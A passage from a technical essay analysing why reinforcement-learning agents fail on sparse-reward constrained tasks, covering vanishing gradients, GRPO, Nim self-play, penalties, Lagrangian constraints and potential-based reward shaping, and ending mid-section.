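Agarwal and colleagues proved a strong version of the vanishing gradient for a chain of H + 2 states. The agent starts at one end, the reward is at the other, and in each state only one of four actions leads towards it. The policy gives every action some probability, but gives the right one less than 1/4. With a discount factor of γ = H/(H + 1), the length of the gradient is at most

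$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4},$$

while the policy's value falls short of the best possible by at least about (H + 1)/8. For H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹ and the shortfall is at least 75. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so an algorithm that looks at the curvature of the return learns nothing more.

The bound is for exact gradients, before any sampling error. It assumes that training adjusts the action probabilities directly, rather than the weights of a neural network. It also covers the gradient only for chains of more than 500 states, so it does not strictly apply to a puzzle with 22 placements.

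Despite the theorem, methods that explore systematically can solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast more generally, noting that standard policy-gradient methods can need exponentially many samples from a single starting state because they do not actively explore. Better guarantees exist when training episodes start from many different states.

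*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) uses a newer result to motivate a new training algorithm. In its Corollary 3.1, the policy gradient goes to zero as ε does, where ε is an upper bound on the probability of a positive reward under any stochastic policy. The corollary assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that the gradient of the log-probability of an action has bounded length.

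The corollary is weaker than it looks because "any stochastic policy" includes policies that are almost perfect. On the 11 × 11 grid, a policy that nearly always reproduces one of the 1,120 solutions earns the final reward in nearly every episode, so ε can't be close to zero. The corollary describes tasks in which even the best policy rarely earns a reward. For a solvable puzzle, the bound pTκ is more useful because p depends only on the current policy.

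### Groups of answers with few successes

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train them on questions whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline instead of using a critic.

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, calculated what happens when the reward is 1 or 0. An answer gets a positive advantage if it is right and at least one other answer in its group of N is wrong. It gets a negative advantage if it is wrong and at least one other is right. The probabilities are

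$$p_+=p\,(1-p^{N-1}),\qquad p_-=(1-p)\,\big(1-(1-p)^{N-1}\big).$$

For p = 0.01 and groups of 8 answers, about 6.7% of answers get a negative advantage and only 1% a positive one. The other 92.3% belong to groups in which every answer failed (or, very rarely, every answer succeeded), so their advantage is zero.

Sana and colleagues argue that the many failures can dominate the update and suppress partly useful reasoning. The number of failures overstates this danger. As p falls, the ratio of failures to successes in groups with at least one success approaches N − 1, which is 7 here, because almost all of these groups have exactly one success. That success has an advantage of 7/8 relative to the group average of 1/8, and each of the seven failures has −1/8, so the advantages cancel exactly.

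Reducing the weight of the failures did help in their main experiment, though. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to find the cause of faults in 5G networks. The model reached a reward of 0.72 with full weight on the failures and 0.83 with a weight of 0.6. With no weight on the failures, the reward was 0.71 and the answers shrank to 16 tokens on average, so the failures contained useful information.

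The gains were less clear where successes were rarest. On arithmetic puzzles with four numbers, the same model scored 0.17 with an adaptive version of the method and 0.19 with plain GRPO after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps, it scored 0.23 with the adaptive version and 0.20 with plain GRPO. Changing the weights cannot help in a group without a success, because the group's learning signal is zero whatever its weight. Each batch held 16 questions with 8 answers each, so if p were 0.01 on every question, 28% of batches would contain no correct answer.

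### Self-play in Nim

Learning can stall as a problem grows for reasons other than rare rewards. In the game of Nim, for example, rewards are never rare. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Every game has a winner, so a program that plays against itself gets as many wins as losses on a board of any size.

Perfect play needs only a short calculation based on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise some move makes every count even, and that move wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the column counts for the first four heaps are already even, so taking all nine counters from the last heap wins.

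In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program modelled on AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go. A policy network suggests moves, a value network estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both. Several 2026 reports on the flaws of game-playing AI are based on this study. Queen Mary University of London announced the journal version in March in *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026).

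The program did well on some five-heap positions and gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. With seven heaps, its preferred move was hardly better than a random choice, although Zhou and Riis had doubled the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move. On the opening position, it gave every move almost the same probability, and it found none of the three winning moves after more than four million simulations.

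They also reported that the value network's accuracy fell from 90% with five heaps to about 50% with seven, which they compared with random guessing. That comparison is misleading because most positions are wins for the player to move. With five heaps, exactly 384 of the 3,840 positions are losses, so a program that always answers "win" would also score 90%. With seven heaps, it would score almost 94%. The evidence from the policy network is stronger.

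Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments to find the cause. In one, they replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position and need no general rule. On the five-heap board, the policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the game. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program with networks learned it within ten rounds of training.

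Zhou and Riis concluded that the networks' difficulty with parity was the main obstacle. The lookup tables support this for the small board, because the same training method did better without a network. But they didn't run either control with seven heaps, where learning stalled. Training a table would also be hard there, with 645,120 positions to visit one by one. The changed game is weaker evidence, because "always take one" is an easy strategy for many reasons besides the absence of parity.

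Noisy feedback probably contributed too. The program labels every position in a game with the final result, so if a player reaches a winning position and then blunders, it labels that position a loss. An all-or-nothing reward has the same effect in the No-Three-in-Line problem, where a good opening earns 0 if a later placement puts three points in a line.

### Could the network represent the rule?

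Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that some networks cannot compute parity for inputs of every size. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, bounded set. Such networks can compute only functions in the class AC⁰, which are those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input size. Parity is not in AC⁰, so these networks cannot play perfect Nim on boards of every size. Riis stresses that the theorem does not predict what training will achieve, and ordinary networks do not meet its assumptions.

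The rule about lines does not have this problem. An AND gate for each triple of cells in a line can detect whether all three are full, and a single OR gate can combine their outputs. The 11 × 11 grid needs 6,992 AND gates, and the circuit has two layers on a grid of any size. The check is therefore in AC⁰, so the theorem about Nim gives no reason to expect failure on this puzzle.

The agent's network could still have been too small. One simple way to find the forbidden cells is to use a hidden unit for each line through at least three cells, which switches on when the line holds two points. This takes 406 units on the 10 × 10 grid and 628 on the 11 × 11 grid. The first hidden layer had 512 units, which is enough for this design on the 10 × 10 grid, where the agent succeeded, but not on the 11 × 11 grid, where it failed.

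That may be a coincidence. A more efficient design could need fewer units, and nobody has published an analysis of what the trained network computes. The agent also has to avoid dead ends, so recognising forbidden cells is only part of its task. A simple test would be to train the same agent on the 11 × 11 grid with 1,024 units per layer.

### Could training have lost a good policy?

It is also possible that the agent found full solutions and then stopped producing them. Agarwal and colleagues show one way a policy can get stuck. When a softmax produces the action probabilities, the gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. If an unlucky series of updates has pushed the probability of a good move close to zero, the gradient for that move is also close to zero, even if its advantage is large. The agent then takes a long time to recover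 the move.

The evaluations were about 16 updates apart, so they could easily have missed this. For example, a policy could have solved the grid for ten updates and then deteriorated before the next evaluation.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different things, and most of the predictions need only a fuller record of training or one more run.

| Explanation | What the training record would show | A further test |
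|---|---|---|
| Too few successes | Perfect episodes are absent or very rare throughout | Start episodes from part of a known solution; the agent should then learn to finish the grid |
| Dead ends | No permitted cell remains when the agent first breaks the rule | Block every forbidden cell; the agent should still get stuck below 22 points |
| Network too small | The agent breaks the rule while permitted cells remain, even late in training | Train the network to mark forbidden cells on labelled grids; it should fail with 512 units and succeed with more |
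| Unstable training | Perfect episodes appear, become more common and then disappear | Repeat the run with a lower learning rate; the successes should last |

More than one explanation may hold. For example, an agent that keeps running into dead ends will also have few successes. The test with labelled grids is the easiest to interpret because it involves no reward and no exploration.

Riis ran a comparable test for Nim, training a network on a million labelled examples with boards of 20 heaps. The network had to find the reply that restores even counts after an opponent's move. Its accuracy stayed low when its input was only the current board, but it learned the task when the input also included the board before the opponent's move, because comparing the two boards shows what changed. Both versions were given the correct answer for every example, so a shortage of rewards cannot explain the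 difference.

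## Penalties for violations

When every episode in a batch fails, a reward for full success gives the agent nothing to learn from. A penalty still helps if only some of those episodes violate the constraint. Suppose eight episodes all fail, and three include a violation, penalized by 1. The average return is −0.375, so the three violating episodes have an advantage of −0.625 and the other five have +0.375. The update makes the violation less likely. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, recommend penalties for language-model agents on these grounds. They argue that a program can often detect a bad move reliably, even when it cannot judge whether an unfinished attempt is making progress.

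But the five episodes with a positive advantage failed as well, and an agent that did nothing at all would have been among them.

### Too small or too large

Take an agent that can either act or pass in each round. Passing earns 0. Acting earns 1 if the result is valid and −λ if it breaks the rule. If the agent's actions are valid with probability q, acting earns on average

$$q-\lambda(1-q)=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda,$$

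which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study this rule in language models, where passing means declining to answer.

If the agent keeps the rule with probability q = 0.6 when it acts, and the penalty for a violation is λ = 1, acting earns 0.2 on average, so the agent always acts and breaks the rule in 40% of rounds. With λ = 2, acting earns −0.2 on average, so the agent always passes. The agent switches between these behaviors at λ = 1.5, and changing the penalty alone can't make it both act and reliably keep the rule. It needs a higher q, which usually comes from practice, and an agent that always passes doesn't practice.

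The right penalty therefore depends on how skilled the agent is. An agent with q = 0.1 does better by passing once λ exceeds 0.11, while one with q = 0.99 does better by acting at any λ below 99. The agent in the No-Three-in-Line experiment had to place all 2n points, so its penalty of −10 could not make it pass.

### Agents that stop acting

This calculation assumes the agent can decide separately in each situation. Suppose a quarter of the questions are easy, with q = 0.9, and the rest are hard, with q = 0.2. With λ = 1, answering an easy question earns 0.8 on average and answering a hard one earns −0.6. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.2 over all questions, while answering everything averages −0.25.

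Che and colleagues prove that training finds something close to the best policy if each question has its own adjustable score for answering. If the questions share a few parameters, losses on the hard ones can lower the score for all of them. Under the conditions of their theorem, the average reward then rises towards zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. In the example, the reward curve would rise from −0.25 to 0 and look like progress, although the agent was giving up on questions it could answer. In practice, they also found that within ten updates a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

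The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If only one of eight attempts answers and the other seven pass, the advantage of that answer is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Che and colleagues calculate that when answers are this rare, a penalty of 4.5 works like a penalty of 1. The agent then learns to answer whenever q exceeds 0.5, rather than 0.82, the threshold under the rule as written.

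Li and Shi report that penalties need not make an agent passive if they are combined with a reward for completing the task. Training on penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every run, a result they call the "inaction trap". On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in a real command shell, a small language model trained with both penalties and the completion reward averaged 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 with the completion reward alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4.

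Li and Shi base their design rules on this trap. A penalty should apply to a specific action that a program can check, never to a lack of progress, and the outcome reward should remain the main reason to act. Each penalty should be paired with a credit for the corresponding correct action. The agent must also be able to reach that action early in training, so Li and Shi start with a few demonstrations. In their tests, penalties without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

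This evidence applies only partly to hard constraints. The model completed about 10% of the TerminalBench tasks with either reward, so the test is weak evidence about keeping a high success rate. An agent could also break a rule and still complete the task. In the No-Three-in-Line problem, a single violation fails the task, so an average of 0.66 per episode would invalidate many grids.

### Four penalties on four maps

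Huang and Ontañón ran the classic controlled test of penalty size in μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each resource it harvests and another 1 for bringing it back to base. To issue a command, it must first pick the map cell of one of its own units, and usually only two cells qualify. A random pick is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. An invalid command does nothing in the game and incurs the penalty.

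They trained PPO for 500,000 steps on each of four map sizes, with four penalties and four random seeds for each combination. The table shows the average return at the end of training.

| Map | No penalty | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

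Agents whose invalid unit choices a mask had removed scored 40 on every map. Penalties came close to this only on the smallest map, and even there the smallest penalty did best. (The 30.00 for a penalty of −0.1 is what three runs at 40 and one at 0 would give, so the penalty may have worked fully in some runs and not at all in another.)

The agent with a penalty of −1 on the 4 × 4 map made no invalid unit choices by the end of training, but it also earned no reward. In the first few episodes, an agent choosing at random picks an invalid cell in seven out of eight steps, or about 175 times in a 200-step episode. The penalties total 175 at −1 each, far more than the reward of 40 that a good agent collects, but only 1.75 at −0.01 each. Under the larger penalty, the quickest way to improve is therefore to pick a valid unit and have it do nothing, which the game allows.

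Huang and Ontañón write that penalties discourage exploration and that agents can struggle to find even their first reward. They give the example of agents with a penalty of −0.01 on the 10 × 10 map, which they say needed 3.43% of training to find it. Their results table, however, lists 1.57% for that setting and 3.43% for a penalty of −1. Agents with no penalty needed 3.41%, so the penalty can hardly have delayed the discovery. On the 4 × 4 map, agents with the −1 penalty found their first reward after only 0.53% of training, or about 2,650 steps, and then learned to stop harvesting.

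On the larger maps, agents trained with penalties usually learned to avoid invalid choices but still failed at the task. Without a penalty, agents on the 24 × 24 map picked a cell with no usable unit about 198 times per episode. With a penalty of −0.01 or −0.1, they never did, yet their returns stayed at 0.5 or below. The penalties did not make useful choices more common, but they did not cause the failure on this map either, since agents without a penalty did no better.

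### Losing a move before it is needed

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, propose a mechanism that could explain part of this. Suppressing an action where it is useless can also suppress it where it is needed. For example, if an agent starts in a long corridor with a staircase at the end, the action "descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. Because the same network also controls the agent at the staircase, "descend" may already be very unlikely there when the agent first arrives and needs it.

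Their theorem covers a policy that computes the score of each action a from a list of features φ(s) describing the state, as the last layer of a neural network does. Let s* be an unvisited state where a is valid, and suppose that a is invalid in every state the agent has visited. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
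- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, weighted by how strongly training pushes the action down in each of them.

The second condition says that this quantity is positive at every update τ:

$$\kappa_\tau=\eta\,\phi(s^*)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where η is the learning rate. It is easy to meet. If no feature is ever negative, which is true of many common network layers, one active feature shared with a visited state is enough.

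Each update lowers the score of a at s* by κ. Let K be the sum of these reductions over T updates. The changes to the scores of all n actions add up to zero, so the other scores rise on average, and if all actions were equally likely at the start,

$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*)\le\frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. Once the reductions add up to K = 5, it is at most 0.00016. The agent would then have to reach the staircase more than 6,000 times, on average, before it tried to descend once.

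Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound is exponential in K. K grows more slowly as training continues, because κ shrinks as the action becomes rarer in the visited states. In the simplest case, all states have the same features and the advantage stays constant. If the first update lowers the score by 0.01, reaching K = 5 takes about 14,700 updates, not the 500 that a constant rate would imply. The action's probability in this case falls roughly in proportion to 1/T.

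An entropy bonus keeps the probability above a minimum, but at common settings that minimum is too small to be useful. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an entropy weight of 0.01, it is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. Craftax gives no explicit penalty for an invalid move, so a wasted turn was enough to suppress the action. A penalty makes the advantage of the invalid move more negative, so it should speed up the suppression, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not compare penalty sizes.

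Suppression delayed learning in these runs and lowered final scores somewhat, but the agents eventually recovered. After a billion frames, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. A simpler network scored 26.9 without a mask and 30.4 with one.

Something similar may happen when an agent places points on a grid, but this is only an inference. The theorem does not apply directly, because every cell is permitted on the empty grid, so no placement is invalid in all visited states. A weaker effect is possible if a cell is forbidden in almost every crowded grid the agent sees. The penalties could then make the agent unlikely to choose that cell in crowded grids generally, including the rare one where it is the only way to finish. Removing one point from known solutions and measuring how often a trained agent puts it back would test this.

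### Limits instead of fixed prices

Constrained training avoids having to guess the penalty in advance. It keeps a separate count of violations, called the cost, and the designer sets a limit d on the average cost per episode. The task is then to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ the expected cost. The usual method turns this into a single objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty that changes during training:

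$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

Training updates the policy to increase this objective and updates the multiplier using the second formula, with step size $\eta_\lambda$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations that rises when the cost exceeds the limit and can fall when the policy becomes safe.

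For the agent that can act or pass, with q = 0.6, any fixed penalty other than exactly 1.5 makes it either always act or always pass. If the limit is 0.1 violations per round, the best policy acts in a quarter of the rounds, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier changes after each round. With a step size of 0.5, it rises by 0.15 when the agent acts and falls by 0.05 when it passes. If the agent switches as soon as the multiplier crosses 1.5, it acts about once for every three passes and meets the limit on average.

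Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that fixed penalties can fail in the same way in a problem with a single variable. Every coefficient below 1 leads to a solution that violates the constraint, and every coefficient above 1 leads to one that satisfies it by far more than necessary, which worsens the objective. Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero, and finding a good coefficient took seven full training runs.

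A multiplier that reacts late can also make training swing between too many violations and too much caution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more responsive multiplier update and reports up to 74% fewer violations.

### Several rules at once

Tuning penalties becomes much harder with more than one requirement. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained video game agents to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination.

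| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met them and did well at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With five requirements, an agent trained with multipliers alone met all of them but failed to reach the goal. The multipliers had made it passive, as a large fixed penalty can.

Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short, the multiplier for success also increased the weight of the main reward, which gives feedback along the way. The agent could then learn to reach the goal while violating the other requirements, and correct those violations later. It met all five requirements and solved the task. Roy and colleagues also scaled the multipliers so that they and the weight of the main reward added up to 1. Without this scaling,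 the multiplier for a requirement the agent could not meet grew until training collapsed.

The comparison somewhat favours the multipliers, because the agents using them trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the penalty search trained for only 3 million. Still, the search used about a billion steps in total and found no penalties that worked when there were three requirements. All of these experiments used soft actor-critic, a different algorithm from PPO.

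A later experiment, in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), did use PPO. Its agents had to collect data and then move to set end positions. Averaged over 30 runs, they needed about 106 steps with a large penalty for failing, 28 with no penalty and 18 with a multiplier.

### An average is not a guarantee

Roy and colleagues expressed their requirements as rates, so an agent that may spend 1% of its time in lava can touch lava in every episode and still comply. This is acceptable for a game character but not when the constraint is hard. Limits on expected cost have the same weakness, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety guarantee does not cover every individual episode.

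Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a cost limit of 25. If a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten, its average cost is 10. The policy satisfies the limit, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The multiplier can't correct this because it responds only to the average.

They then measured the worst 10% of episodes for five standard constrained algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of those episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, even though the algorithms are designed to keep average cost below it. The exception was constrained policy optimization (CPO), whose average cost was 19 on one task. Its worst episodes still averaged 139, and its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

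Stricter constraints did not solve the problem on that task. Tetteh and Fleming tested four approaches, including multipliers that respond to the worst episodes instead of the average. As they increased the pressure, the return fell towards zero while the worst episodes remained far over the limit. On simulated running tasks, however, they got the worst episodes under control without losing the return. They suggest that this works where the policy already produces safe, successful episodes fairly often. If so, stricter constraints will help least where valid successes are rare.

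### A limit of zero

Costs are never negative, so limiting the average cost to zero means that violations have probability zero in every episode. However, the agent that acts validly with probability q = 0.6 can meet this limit only by never acting.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out another difficulty. With d = 0, the multiplier can only rise, because the cost can't fall below the limit. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent may stay unsafe, and if it grows too high, it can't come back down. They trained 11 algorithms with a limit of zero on simulated robot tasks, including one in which a robot had to reach goals among many hazards. The table gives results for five of the algorithms, and its last column counts the return of any episode with a violation as 0.

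| Algorithm | Episodes without a violation | Average return from safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 79% | 0.09 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 47% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 2.2 |

Whenever the policy is over the cost limit, CPO ignores the task reward and only tries to reduce the cost. When the limit is zero, the policy is over it almost all the time, which helps explain CPO's poor return. SB-TRPO, Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, requires each update to make only 75% of the cost reduction it could achieve and uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. This gives a better compromise between cost and return, but about a third of its episodes still contain a violation.

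A multiplier with a limit of zero violations would keep raising the No-Three-in-Line agent's penalty above 10 for as long as violations occurred. A higher penalty might make the agent avoid openings that lead to dead ends, but it would not help once the agent was in one, because the agent cannot pass.

Penalties also treat a known fact as if it were uncertain. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) argues that penalising invalid actions mixes two kinds of signal. Rewards can be noisy, so an agent needs many samples to estimate them, but in the paper's setting an action's validity in a given state never changes, and one attempt reveals it. The same is true of the rule about lines. PPO nevertheless averages the penalty with every other reward, so a forbidden placement becomes less likely only gradually, and the agent may repeat it many times.

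## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A badly chosen penalty can teach an agent to stop acting, and a badly chosen bonus can do as much harm. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent gained reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

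Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states that leads to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each step forward earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If each step back also loses an extra 3, the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

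Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the failure with PPO. Their agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a wall or in a strip of lava. With a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, none of 20 agents learned its task. Stepping back and forth between two cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

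### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to close this loophole. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole episode, almost all of these additions cancel. The discounted sum is

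$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every episode of the No-Three-in-Line problem starts from the empty grid, so shaping lowers every return by the same constant and does not change the ranking of policies by expected return.

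The reward in the 11 × 11 experiment can change which policy is best, because it can rank a policy that reliably comes close to a solution above one that occasionally finds a full solution. If the original reward is 1 for a full solution and 0 for anything else, no choice of potential function can produce that ranking.

The final state needs separate treatment in finite episodes, however. In an endless task, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, but after 22 placements with γ = 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is still 0.80. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the leftover term can favour some policies over others because the agent's actions influence where the episode ends. The standard remedy, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

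On the 3 × 3 grid, shaping can change the best policy if the final potential is not zero. Let Φ be the number of free cells, meaning empty cells that the agent could fill without completing a line of three. Set γ to 1, and suppose that an episode stops at the first violation. The empty grid has Φ = 9. A full solution leaves no free cells, so its shaped return is 1 + 0 − 9 = −8. An agent that fills the top row with its first three points breaks the rule but leaves six free cells, so its return is 0 + 6 − 9 = −3. The best policy would therefore be to break the rule immediately. With a final potential of zero, the rule-breaking episode earns −9 and the full solution still earns −8.

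Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward may make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that other forms of shaping reward may still be useful, but none is safe for all possible rules of movement. In the No-Three-in-Line problem, the rules are known and placed points stay where they are, so the agent cannot return to an earlier grid. A designer can therefore use other rewards, including partial credit, but has to check separately that they do not favour invalid grids.

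### Counting the free cells

The number of free cells is a natural potential for this puzzle, because an agent that uses them up too quickly will have nowhere left to go. Suppose two points are already on the 3 × 3 grid:

```
● . .
. . ●
. . .
```

All seven empty cells are free, so Φ = 7. The table shows four possible placements, again with γ = 1. Both full solutions contain the middle cell of every side, which makes dead ends easy to spot.

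| Next point | Free cells afterwards | Shaping reward | Full solution still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom middle | 6 | −1 | yes |
| Top right | 4 | −3 | no |
| Bottom left | 5 | −2 | no |
| Middle left | 4 | −3 | yes |

The shaping reward gets the first two rows right. A point in the bottom middle cell, which belongs to the solution, removes only one free cell. A point in the top right corner removes three and blocks the top middle cell, which every solution needs.

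The penalties in the last two rows are in the wrong order. Placing a point in the bottom left corner blocks the middle left cell, which makes a solution impossible, but the agent loses only 2. It loses 3 for placing a point in the middle left cell, which keeps a solution possible. On the empty grid the potential gives no guidance, because every first placement leaves eight free cells, even a placement in the centre, which makes success impossible.

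Larger grids create more opportunities for this kind of error. The greedy procedure that generates PatternBoost's training examples uses the same count, and its designers report that it found no full solution on the 14 × 14 grid.

### With full returns, shaping is only a baseline

Policy-gradient training reveals a deeper limit. Suppose the algorithm judges each action by its *return to go*, the sum of all rewards from that action to the end of the episode. The telescoping sum works from any starting point, so the shaped return to go from step t is

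$$\tilde G_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the original return to go. The amount that shaping subtracts depends on the state in which the agent acted. The chosen action has no effect on it.

In the example, the shaping rewards for every continuation from the two-point grid add up to −7. The bottom middle cell gives −1 now and −6 later, the top right corner gives −3 now and −4 later, and the bottom left corner gives −2 now and −5 later. This removes both the misleading comparison between the last two rows of the table and the helpful one between the first two.

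Subtracting a baseline, a quantity that depends only on the state, leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses this argument to show that two different rewards for a language model give REINFORCE the same expected gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, reached the same conclusion for shaping in general. In their derivation, shaping lowers both Q and V by Φ(s), so the advantage Q − V stays the same for every policy.

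This matters most for an all-or-nothing reward, whose expected gradient is proportional to the success probability p. If p is one in a million, it stays one in a million under any potential, and the bound pTκ from the earlier analysis holds with or without shaping. In a batch without a success, the shaped return to go from state s is −Φ(s), whatever the agent did next.

Shaping can change the noise in the gradient estimate, because it acts as a baseline. A baseline reduces the variance of the estimate when it is close to the expected return from each state, and increases it when it is far off. On the empty 3 × 3 grid, Φ, the number of free cells, is 9, far from the expected return of 1/42. For a batch of 42 random episodes, the true gradient for the centre cell is about −0.0026, and the estimate's typical random error is also about 0.0026. If the algorithm has no other baseline, subtracting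 9 from every return raises that error to about 0.44.

A critic that learns the shaped values will remove this extra noise. But an accurate critic already provides a nearly ideal baseline without shaping, so even a well-chosen Φ adds little.

### A critic that looks only a few steps ahead

The argument changes when the algorithm does not wait for the full return. Many PPO programs use *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the same 2015 paper. GAE starts from the critic's one-step estimate, $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, and adds up the estimates from later steps with shrinking weights:

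$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the formula gives the full return minus V(s_t), which is correct on average however poor the critic is. At λ = 0, the next reward and the critic's estimate of the next state's value replace the full return. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but let the critic's errors affect the gradient.

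Schulman and colleagues note that the one-step estimate has the form of a shaped reward, with V as the potential. They describe GAE as reward shaping followed by a steeper discount, γλ in place of γ. An agent trained with GAE therefore already receives potential-based shaping from its own critic, and any Φ the designer supplies is added to this shaping.

Its effect on the advantage estimate, before the critic has adapted, follows from the same kind of cancellation:

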